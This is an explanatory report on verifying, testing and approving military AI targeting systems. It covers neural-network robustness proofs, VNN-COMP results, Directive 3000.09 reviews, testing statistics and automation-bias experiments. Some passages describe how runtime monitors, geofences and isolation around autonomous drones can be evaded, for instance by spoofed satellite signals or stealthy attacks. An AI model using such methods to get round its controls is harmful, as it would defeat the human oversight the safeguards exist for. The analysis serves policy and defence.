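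With ε = 0.3, the score lies between −0.4 and 1.4, so the label is no longer certain. The input a = 0.7, b = 0.8 scores −0.4 and loses the label "vehicle", so it is a real counterexample. For small ε, the lowest score is 0.5 − 3ε, so the guarantee holds if ε is less than one sixth.

Larger networks are much harder to check, because their neurons share inputs. Suppose two neurons both calculate ReLU(a), and the network subtracts one from the other and adds 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But a quick method that tracks only the range of each neuron does not account for the fact that they rise and fall together. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the method gives a range of −0.1 to 0.3 for the score, so it fails to certify the label even though the label never changes.

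An exact method has to consider whether each ReLU passes its number through or turns it into zero. Every neuron that could do either doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons give about a billion combinations and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. The best tools avoid most of this work by calculating quick bounds first, splitting a neuron into its two cases only where the bounds are inconclusive, and dropping any branch once they prove it safe. This often works, but a hard problem can still exceed any time limit.

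An annual competition tests tools that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems based on 553 networks. The smallest network had about 100 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million. The inclusion of a network that large does not show that verifiers routinely manage that size, because a tool could run out of time and score nothing. Many of the image networks had between 500,000 and 4 million parameters, while large language models have many billions.

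These image problems usually concern small changes to a single picture. For the largest network, the rules allowed an average of 20 minutes per problem. A drone camera might record 30 pictures a second, and a high-definition colour frame contains about 6 million numbers, 40 times as many as that network takes in. An army could not certify each frame as it arrived, and a certificate for an earlier picture covers a new one only if every pixel is within ε of its earlier value.

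Verifiers can also be wrong. Many calculate with exact numbers, whereas the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so a score very close to zero may be positive in one calculation and negative in the other. Ladner and colleagues describe new rules for such cases but accept that no rule removes the problem completely. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, a sensible ratio if someone's safety in flight might depend on the result.

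Proofs are most promising for small networks that control movement. One benchmark uses networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and engineers can write rules about distances, angles and speeds that cover a whole range of encounters. A military could reasonably demand proof that a network steering an aircraft follows such rules. Equivalent rules would be much harder to write for a network that chooses what to attack.

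### Why a stable label is not a lawful target

Suppose the picture at a = 1, b = 0.5 shows the timber lorry, and a positive score means "launcher". The arithmetic and the certificate are unchanged, but the certificate now proves that the network will keep labelling the lorry a launcher if the light changes slightly. A network that labelled every picture a launcher would be perfectly robust at any ε, because its label would never change.

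Larger training sets and better tests can reduce such errors, which would be a real gain, but a correct label would not settle whether an attack is lawful. In the 2019 raid in Syria, the model correctly identified a vehicle, and the dispute is about whether the men in it were a threat.

To prove that a system attacks only lawful targets, someone would have to define a lawful target in terms that a computer can check. Even for ordinary software, some specifications are far harder to write than others. A compiler can be specified in one sentence: the program it produces must do the same thing as the original program. A kernel needs a long specification, as Fisher and colleagues point out. The terms of the law of war are harder still to specify, because they depend on facts that sensors often cannot detect and on judgements that competent lawyers dispute.

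Appearance alone does not show whether someone is a "combatant" who may lawfully be attacked. A soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds put him out of the fight, is no longer a lawful target, although his uniform and rifle may look the same from the air. "Civilian object" is no easier to specify, because the law defines it as anything that is not a military objective. A school can become a military objective when troops fire from its roof, even if the building does not change. A specification could refer to the troops, but the computer would still have to determine whether they were there, whose they were and whether they had left.

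"Proportionate" is the hardest of the three. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so two careful officers with the same intelligence may disagree about whether destroying one launcher justifies a serious risk to a family next door. The answer may also change if the launcher is about to fire at a city.

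A programmer can avoid the difficulty by choosing a number, but the law requires a judgement about each attack, so the proof would cover a different rule. For example, an Israeli source described a "Collateral Damage 5" directive, which set a limit of five expected civilian deaths. That limit is precise, and a computer could check it almost instantly once someone supplied the estimate. Engineers could prove that software never broke it.

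Armies let people decide what is "proportionate" without a formal definition, which is some reason not to ban all software that lacks a complete specification. It does not justify calling the software proven, however, because the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done, and a court may examine that afterwards.

An enemy makes these problems worse by changing what the sensors detect. Robustness proofs cover only small changes, and an enemy has no reason to keep its changes small. If a crew in the two-input example covers its vehicle with leafy netting and raises b from 0.5 to 1.1, the score falls to −0.1 and the system no longer applies the label. An inflatable launcher would have the opposite effect, raising the score and producing a false label. Engineers cannot solve this by choosing a huge ε, because the neighbourhood would then include pictures of things that should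 have different labels.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* describes formal methods as "universally applicable". That is a reasonable goal for the code in old weapons, but there is currently no accepted statement to prove about the decision of whom to attack.

### Proved limits around an unproved model

Since nobody can prove the model right, engineers can try to limit the damage it does when it is wrong. The HACMS approach is to isolate it. In a strike, isolation could stop an enemy who had hacked the camera from seizing the flight controls or sending a release command directly to the weapon. This protection is valuable because an enemy who captured a whole fleet this way could turn it on the army that owned it. Isolation would not stop the camera from reporting a lorry as a launcher, because the camera must still be allowed to send reports. Even the protection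 against hackers is incomplete. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens drones protected only by isolation, as well as those protected only by a monitor that watches their messages in flight.

A checker, a small, formally verified program between the targeting software and the weapon, adds a test of the action itself. It could permit a release only if an authorised person has signed the order in the last ten minutes, the aim point lies within 20 metres of the coordinates in that order, and no protected site is within 500 metres. Such a checker would catch a mistyped coordinate that moved the aim point, an old order that someone sent twice, and an attack beside a listed hospital. If the weapon's position could be wrong by 30 metres, the engineers would have to set the limit at 530 metres to guarantee 500.

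The checker would not protect a farmhouse that was not on the list or a clinic that moved yesterday. It would also approve the strike on the timber lorry, because an authorised person had signed an order with accurate coordinates. It would sometimes block a lawful attack, such as one on a launcher that an enemy had deliberately parked beside a hospital and was about to fire. Commanders would want a way to override it in such cases. If they used the override often, the proof would not apply to many of their strikes.

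"Guaranteed safe AI", the approach that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build, is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Its proofs would limit the probability of harm, provided that a mathematical model of the world was accurate. If each strike provably had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unlawful, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would include at most 1.3 unlawful strikes on average. But the model would have to contain a reliable probability that the people in each building were civilians, and working that out is most of the problem that the AI was supposed to solve.

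DARPA's *CLARA* criticises attaching safeguards to a finished model, calling this "tack-on" approach "an importantly limited way of providing assurance or safeguards". It lists the kill web, a network that can connect many sensors with many weapons, among the possible uses of its alternative. The criticism is reasonable for a checker that must judge whether a target is lawful, but less convincing for one that only compares two sets of coordinates, because that comparison does not depend on how the model works.

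Limits on place and time are the most practical of these measures, because a computer can measure both. In its last phase, HACMS gave the helicopter a geofence, a program that overrides everything else if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers proved the software correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. On an autonomous weapon, a geofence could keep a drone that was hunting radars over a desert from drifting over a town. The geofence needs accurate position data, so an enemy who sends false satellite signals might move the drone out of the area without triggering it. The designers must also specify what the drone does when its position is uncertain, because it can't just stop in the air.

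A geofence does not distinguish between the people inside it, so its value depends on where the commander draws it. An area of open sea might contain only warships, while an area of the same size in Gaza City would contain thousands of civilians. The time limit also matters because people can enter after the commander has checked the area. If the weapon then operates there for 20 minutes, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could enter from almost 20 kilometres away. A two-minute limit would reduce that distance to two kilometres.

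A formally verified timer on board a weapon can end its mission even when jamming blocks a recall order, because the timer needs no radio link. Of all the guarantees discussed here, "this weapon will not attack after 14:20" may be the easiest for a commander to understand and for an engineer to prove, provided that the clock works. However, it would not prevent the weapon from attacking the timber lorry at 14:10.

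### If AI makes proofs much cheaper

Labour is the main practical obstacle to formal verification, and many researchers expect AI to remove it. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. The correctness proof for seL4 took eleven person-years, and if AI had done nine tenths of the work, it would have taken just over one. The AI does not have to be reliable, because a small checker can reject invalid proofs, as in ARIA's plan.

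Some evidence already supports this view. The tool that came second in the 2026 competition, vibecheck, was mostly the work of Anthropic's Claude, which two researchers at Stony Brook University directed over two months. Its competitors included programs that specialists had developed for years. Each wrong answer carried a penalty of 150 points, so vibecheck could hardly have finished second if it had made many mistakes. This does not prove that vibecheck is correct, and a military would want such a proof before relying on it.

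Faster proofs would help most with updates. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026) observes that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the AI models on board may need to change within days or hours. A proof that takes a year is useless for software that changes every week. If AI could repair the proof overnight, the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models would no longer be a reason to leave the surrounding software unproved. The same progress might let engineers certify larger networks, or extend to a whole aircraft the kind of proof that now covers only its kernel.

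The optimists can also reply to the specification problem by arguing that nobody needs to formalise the whole law of war, because a system could have hundreds of proved limits, each preventing one thing that must never happen, such as releasing a weapon without a signed order. AI could suggest limits that people had overlooked and search for ways around the limits. This is the best argument for the approach, which would probably prevent some deaths. But a strike could satisfy every limit and still be unlawful, because the limits don't define what makes a strike lawful.

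More computing power will not settle what the limits should be. If a 500-metre limit around a hospital is too strict, soldiers may die because the weapon would not fire, and if it is too lax, patients may die. An AI system could replay a thousand past strikes and show which ones each distance would have blocked, but officers and lawyers would still have to decide which of those to prevent.

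## How are military AI systems tested and approved?

Nobody can prove that a model labels launchers correctly, so armed forces run trials and officials decide whether the results are good enough. The United States applies its strictest process to autonomous weapons, which may need two rounds of senior approval as well as ordinary testing. A decision-support system such as Maven needs neither round, although a commander who acts on a wrong recommendation can kill the same people as an autonomous weapon that selects the wrong target.

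### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023.

Three officials must approve a drone that finds and attacks radars on its own before it enters formal development, roughly when engineers move from trying out technology to designing the product. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. The officials also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

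Engineers then test the drone under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. Before any unit uses it in operations, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, now with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. This time they look at test results instead of plans. They check that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, and that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it misbehaves. If a later change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings takes the drone well outside what they approved, it needs both reviews again.

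The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it sets no numerical threshold. Its stated aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A single threshold could hardly suit both a ship's gun and a radar-hunting drone, but without one, reviewers decide case by case what is acceptable, and the public does not see their reasoning.

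In its best-known phrase, the directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a human "in the loop", although many people take the phrase to mean that a person must approve every attack. A commander who sends the radar hunter into a chosen area for 20 minutes, knowing what it attacks, may have exercised enough judgment without ever seeing the radar it hits. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because no sailor could approve each shot against a salvo of incoming missiles. Engineers can count how often the drone attacks a decoy, but human judgment is hard to test because what is "appropriate" depends on what the reviewers think a commander ought to know.

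Many weapons with some autonomy never reach those reviewers.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that chooses which radars to attack | Yes, before development and before fielding | It is an autonomous weapon |
| The same drone, retrained to attack a very different kind of target | Yes, both reviews again | The change is substantial |
| A missile that homes in on a tank its gunner chose | No | An operator selected the target |
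| A ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of missiles while a sailor supervises | No | It defends a crewed ship against equipment, not people |
| A jammer that disables enemy drones by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Maven | No | The directive covers only weapon systems |

The exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, its operator must select specific targets, such as a particular column of tanks, and not just a model of tank. A drone that loses its radio link would therefore count as semi-autonomous if it only chased the vehicle its pilot had picked, but as autonomous if it could search for another.

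The directive does not name Maven, but it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The case for excluding Maven is that it has no warhead and a person orders the strike. That case was stronger when the software only drew boxes on video. The platform now sends fire orders directly to artillery computers, so one could argue that it and the guns form a single weapon system. Maven would then come under the directive's testing rules, including the duty to retest after changes. It would still not need the senior review, because the directive treats software that cues and ranks targets as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the targets.

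It is hard to judge how strict the senior review is in practice. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials have repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons since the policy's 2023 rewrite.

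### Has the Pentagon revised or waived it?

The Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the same two reviews in March. Tan reports that President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended on 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also puts the deadline in early September. As of early December, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

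Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who had not seen the revision, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update to the directive could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how Hegseth would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgment. An update could also improve the directive, for example by covering targeting software.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but it is also unclear whether anyone has received a waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver, and must report any change to the directive within 30 days. A notice to Congress need not be public, so the lack of a public announcement would be weak evidence that no waiver has been granted.

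### Why testing learned software is costly

Suppose the Pentagon wants evidence that the radar hunter attacks the wrong thing less than once in 10,000 missions. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the largest p that could still plausibly produce such a clean record, and by convention they set the probability of that record at 5 per cent:

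(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100. They need 3,000 such trials to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials. Even if the drone's true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it would have about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

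If each trial is a 15-minute flight, 30,000 trials take 7,500 hours, or more than ten months of nonstop flying with one drone. Recorded images require far less flying, but the formula assumes that trials are independent, and thirty frames from one second of video are practically a single trial. Someone also has to establish what each image shows, which takes 500 hours at a minute per image, and some images require a visit to the site. Simulated flights cost almost nothing, but they measure the failure rate in the simulator, which may leave out dust, glare or decoys that would cause real failures.

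The trials must also represent the conditions of use. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean flights took place over snow, the bound on the failure rate over snow is 1 in 1,000, and that is the relevant figure in a winter war. This is a practical concern, since Maven's models did worse outside deserts. An enemy adds to the problem by seeking out the conditions in which the system fails, and no random sample of trials can represent that.

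Retraining a model creates another problem, because the earlier trials were run on the old version. Engineers can run the new version on the recorded images overnight and will catch many new faults. But if they keep adjusting a model until it passes the same set of images, it may improve on those images and not on others. The directive requires enough retesting to show that a change has not degraded critical safety features, and it leaves much of the detail to the Pentagon's test office. Restarting the trial count for every update would require 1,000 clean trials a day if the update had to reach the forces within 30 days.

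Small tests are still worth running because they can show that a system is bad. If a model finds only about 60 per cent of vehicles, a test with 100 independently photographed vehicles would show this to within about ten percentage points, and an army would then know not to rely on the model alone. Tens of thousands of trials are needed only to show that failures are extremely rare.

### What has changed since 2025

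The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether systems work in realistic conditions, independently of the people buying them. In December 2024 it issued the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, including those that are not weapons. Less than six months later, Hegseth ordered the office cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed the delivery of weapons. Some of its work may well have been redundant, but machine-learning software needs more testing and retesting than older software. Cutting the independent testers just as the Pentagon buys more of this software almost certainly weakens testing.

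The January 2026 AI strategy, in which Hegseth attacked "blockers" and set the 30-day target for new models, pushed in the same direction. One of its projects, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons in "hours, not years", according to *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI Toward Speed*, a blog post by Sealevel, a company that sells hardware to the military. None of this abolished a particular test, but it gave officials a written argument for shortening tests and no comparable argument for extending them.

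The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, mostly strengthens testing, at least on paper. The instruction covers all the department's software outside early research, including national security systems, so it applies to Maven, which the directive does not cover. It classes AI-written code as "unverified input", which needs much the same review and security testing as code that people write. A person must approve any AI-written change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. For each AI capability, the organisation responsible must set measurable benchmarks, check before deployment that the software meets them, and keep monitoring them afterwards. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that staff could have to answer for code that goes wrong.

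How much this helps will depend on the benchmarks, which each organisation sets for itself within department policy and outside standards. A detector that has to find 80 per cent of vehicles in a desert might pass easily and then fail in a forest. The human review could also become a formality if AI writes code faster than people can read it.

Under the instruction, operational testers must also accept automated test results and data from systems in use, provided they are realistic enough. This could give a test office with half its former staff far more evidence than it could collect itself. Data from the field usually shows whether a radio or an engine worked, but for a targeting model it may show that a missile destroyed a vehicle without showing what the vehicle was.

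On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command and bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that the project's leaders want the command to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027 and plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. They also wrote that Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

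The effect on testing is unclear. The project's office is to try out a new purchasing process with rapid testing and fielding, according to The National Law Review, which also expects the office to oversee testing during development. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. More contact between engineers and the soldiers who fly the drones could produce more trials, in more realistic conditions, than the old system did. But people whose job is to field drones quickly would also help decide whether the drones were ready. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Combining these roles need not be a mistake if an independent office checks the results, but Hegseth cut the office that would do so.

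In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The new name changes no testing rule and does not mean that the office has built superhuman AI. The bigger concern is how little the public can find out about who runs the office and its programmes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that the programme's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

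This office issues guidance under Directive 3000.09 on how to test AI in weapons, and it published general guidance on testing AI in 2024. Stanley promised in the announcement that existing programmes would continue without interruption, but it is unclear whether the 2024 guidance is still in force. The vacancies may be temporary, but for now a company or soldier who finds a fault in Maven cannot look up who is responsible for fixing it.

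### The case for faster approval

Slow testing can also lead to deaths, for example when it delays defences against drones. Much counter-drone equipment is exempt from the senior review because it destroys or jams machines under supervision, but safety reviews, legal reviews, radio frequency allocation and network approval can still delay it for a long time. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to shorten these delays. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials are to grant interim or conditional approval if tests indicate low or manageable risk, while the paperwork continues. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance (Vincent, *Hegseth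 issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

Suppose enemy drones attack a base 100 times a year, its present defences stop 80 of them, and a new system would stop 95. Each year of further testing would let 15 more drones through. A hundred trial interceptions would be enough to show that the improvement is real. Showing that the system will fire on a friendly helicopter less than once in 10,000 activations would take about 30,000 trials, and soldiers would die during the testing. It would be better to field the system early and forbid its use when friendly aircraft are near. The directive is consistent with this approach, since it does not define safety as never engaging a target.

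Two of the memo's rules carry risks. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This should prevent much unnecessary work, but a service could fail to recognise a material change, such as moving the system from Arizona to the Baltic. An official who rejects a request must also sign an explanation, which gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests.

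The argument for fast approval is much weaker for software that recommends people or vehicles to attack. If a defence system misses a drone, soldiers on the base know within seconds and can report the fault. But the staff using targeting software may record a successful strike when it has mistaken a farmer's vehicle for a threat, so fielding the software early won't necessarily reveal its errors. Those errors would also mostly harm people other than the soldiers whom faster approval protects.

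### Purchasing rules written for ordinary software

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a process of short development cycles with frequent feedback from users. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested the pathway's rules on two invented programmes, one for an AI system and one for conventional software. They followed both through the documents and decisions that a programme office must produce during planning, and recorded at each step whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what the programme needed.

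The pathway worked well for building software in modules and for general cybersecurity. It gave weak or no guidance on the quality and origin of training data, on tracing which version of a model produced a result, on when to retrain, and on what to do when performance declines. For example, if a detector finds 80 per cent of vehicles in summer but 70 per cent once the leaves have fallen, the programme office needs to know whether to retrain, retest or withdraw the model, and two offices could reasonably give different answers.

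Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps. Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that a programme office may have to consult. Five deal specifically with AI, and all five supplement the main rules. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a sub-path for AI to the existing process and changing its standard planning documents. This seems proportionate, since much of the process already works.

They examined only the rules, so they could have missed a competent office that wrote a good retraining plan without being required to, or a careless one that ignored a rule. Their list of documents also dates from November 2025, before the software instruction appeared. The instruction's requirement to monitor benchmarks addresses part of their criticism, but its section on AI doesn't set a level of decline at which an office must act.

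### Testing agents that change while in use

AI agents are harder to test than detectors. An agent is a language model with memory and software tools that works through a task in many steps, choosing each step itself. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

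Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* whether current methods could fulfil such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, from trials of single components to monitoring after deployment, and identified eight assumptions that those practices make about the system being tested. They concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

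Some of the assumptions are that testers can describe the system's possible inputs and behaviour in advance. A detector receives a picture and returns a label, so testers can sample pictures. An agent looking for launchers may consult drone video one day and intercepted radio the next, so testers would have to sample its sequences of steps as well as its final answers. Errors also accumulate with each step. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 82 per cent.

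Testing also assumes that a system stays the same after it passes. An agent that remembers its earlier work is not quite the same system a month after the test, even if nobody has installed an update. Testing agents separately can also miss problems that arise when they are combined. For example, one agent might plan a strike that needs a certain tanker aircraft while another assigns the tanker elsewhere. The last assumption is that a person can supervise the system, which gets harder as agents act faster and delegate work to one another.

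According to Richard and colleagues, an army may have a sensible claim, such as "this agent finds launchers reliably", and sound test results, but lack a good argument that the results apply to the agent it has fielded. Rather than dismiss testing, they propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support once the methods mature. For example, an agent might be restricted to a defined mission, with software that enforces hard limits while it runs and measurements of how much its results vary between runs. Test evidence would have an expiry date and someone responsible for renewing it.

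An expiry date would improve on Directive 3000.09, which requires new reviews when a weapon changes substantially. An agent can change a little every day without anyone deciding to change it. Agent Network presumably falls outside the directive anyway, for the same reason as Maven.

The study may miss better methods that armies have not published, and its ten claims are proposals that nobody has yet tried on a fielded military agent. It also largely leaves out human supervision, because studying that requires experiments on people. This is a large omission, since governments usually cite human supervision as the reason to accept software they cannot fully test.

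### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence sets its rules for dependable AI in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The November 2024 version's standard for human involvement is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. Wider British doctrine adds the phrase "meaningful human control", which people may achieve through "context-appropriate human involvement".

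The British wording seems a little stricter than the American, because oversight normally means that somebody is watching the weapon, whereas a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then leave it alone. But "appropriate" gives officials in both countries much the same flexibility, and a minister could defend the 20-minute radar hunt under either phrase.

The more important difference between the British and American rules may be their scope. JSP 936 covers AI in defence generally, so Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web would not be exempt merely because it is not a weapon. In the United States, the standard for human judgment is in Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. The software instruction applies to nearly everything, but it mainly sets technical requirements. Britain's approach is better suited to targeting software, provided that someone defines "dependable"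 in numbers. None of the indicators in the Palantir contract measures accuracy.

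## Does human approval catch the machine's errors?

When critics object that nobody has proved targeting software correct, governments usually answer that a person makes the final decision. The Israeli army says this about Lavender, and American officials say it about Maven. This answers the objection only if that person would notice a wrong recommendation and reject it.

To catch an error, such as a timber lorry labelled as a missile launcher, a reviewer needs enough time to look properly and some information that does not share the model's mistake, such as an older satellite image or a report from someone on the road. They must be able to tell a launcher from a lorry and know when the software is unreliable. Maven's reported success rate of about 60 per cent, for example, dropped to 30 per cent in snow, according to the Brennan Center. The reviewer must also be free to refuse. A commander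 who treats every refusal as a delay reduces that freedom, and a screen full of targets ready to strike may reduce it further. Wood and colleagues mention action bias, a tendency to act when waiting would be wiser, among the habits that decision-support systems may worsen.

Independent information is the easiest of these conditions to overlook, because a targeting process with many stages seems to contain many checks. Suppose five people review each target, and each person misses one wrong target in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss the same wrong target only once in 3,125 cases. But if they all rely on the same outdated database entry, they will probably all miss the error, and the fifth review will add almost nothing. Software can make this problem worse by taking over several stages. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon reportedly used AI in Iran to recommend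 targets and to evaluate whether attacking them was legal. If both functions relied on the same wrong entry, the legal check would repeat the mistake.

### The time for each decision

A headquarters with 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes of review time a day. With 1,000 recommendations a day, the reviewers could spend about 29 minutes on each, which is probably long enough to compare some older images and ask another agency a question. At the US Army's goal of 1,000 an hour, they would have only 72 seconds for each. The headquarters would need 480 reviewers on duty to restore the 29 minutes.

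These averages overstate the time available for each review, because the reviewers have different jobs. If five of the 20 are imagery analysts, each image gets about seven minutes at the daily pace and 18 seconds at the hourly one. A single commander who approved every strike would have 86 seconds for each at the daily pace and 3.6 seconds at the hourly one.

Reviewers do not have to divide their time equally among targets. If 900 of the 1,000 daily targets are easy, such as radars in open desert, and take five minutes each, the other 100 can get four hours each. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which targets are easy, and a site listed in a database as a "military compound" looks easy even if the entry is ten years old.

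### The West Point experiment

A reviewer with plenty of time may still just agree with the machine. The best evidence on whether soldiers do this comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public.

Horowitz and Kahn had designed the test for an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In 2022 they gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. People were especially likely to change their answers when they were told their adviser was well tested. Automation bias also followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If that applies to officers, a short introductory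 course on AI could make some of them trust it too much.

For the new study, a course director at West Point invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 took part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants identified pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy, using a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. Five practice rounds had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of each aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and they could keep or change their answer. The survey described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. In a control condition, participants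 received no advice and could not change their answer.

| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| The same error when the AI was wrong, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct, as a share of the easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
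| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The figures for AI advice cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. In those rounds, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI, the cadets' odds of this error were about 61 per cent lower. The adjusted error rates had 95 per cent confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

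The last two rows may matter more to an army. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human or artificial. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. An officer ought to give weight to test results, so this is encouraging. (The paper's summary tables put overall switching higher, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets switch less on either measure.)

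Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and exposure to AI can improve how officers use it, though they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Their analysis gives some reason for doubt, because participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who made the error. The cadets may have done better for another reason, such as a stronger motive to do a military task well. Samotin works at West Point, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

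The public's practice score is a bigger problem. Guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent, and this group scored 52 per cent with no time limit and the guide in front of them. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so some of their switching may have been reasonable. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the analysis adjusted for practice scores.

### Rejecting good advice

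The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. It occurs when someone rejects an algorithm's correct advice in favour of their own judgment. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

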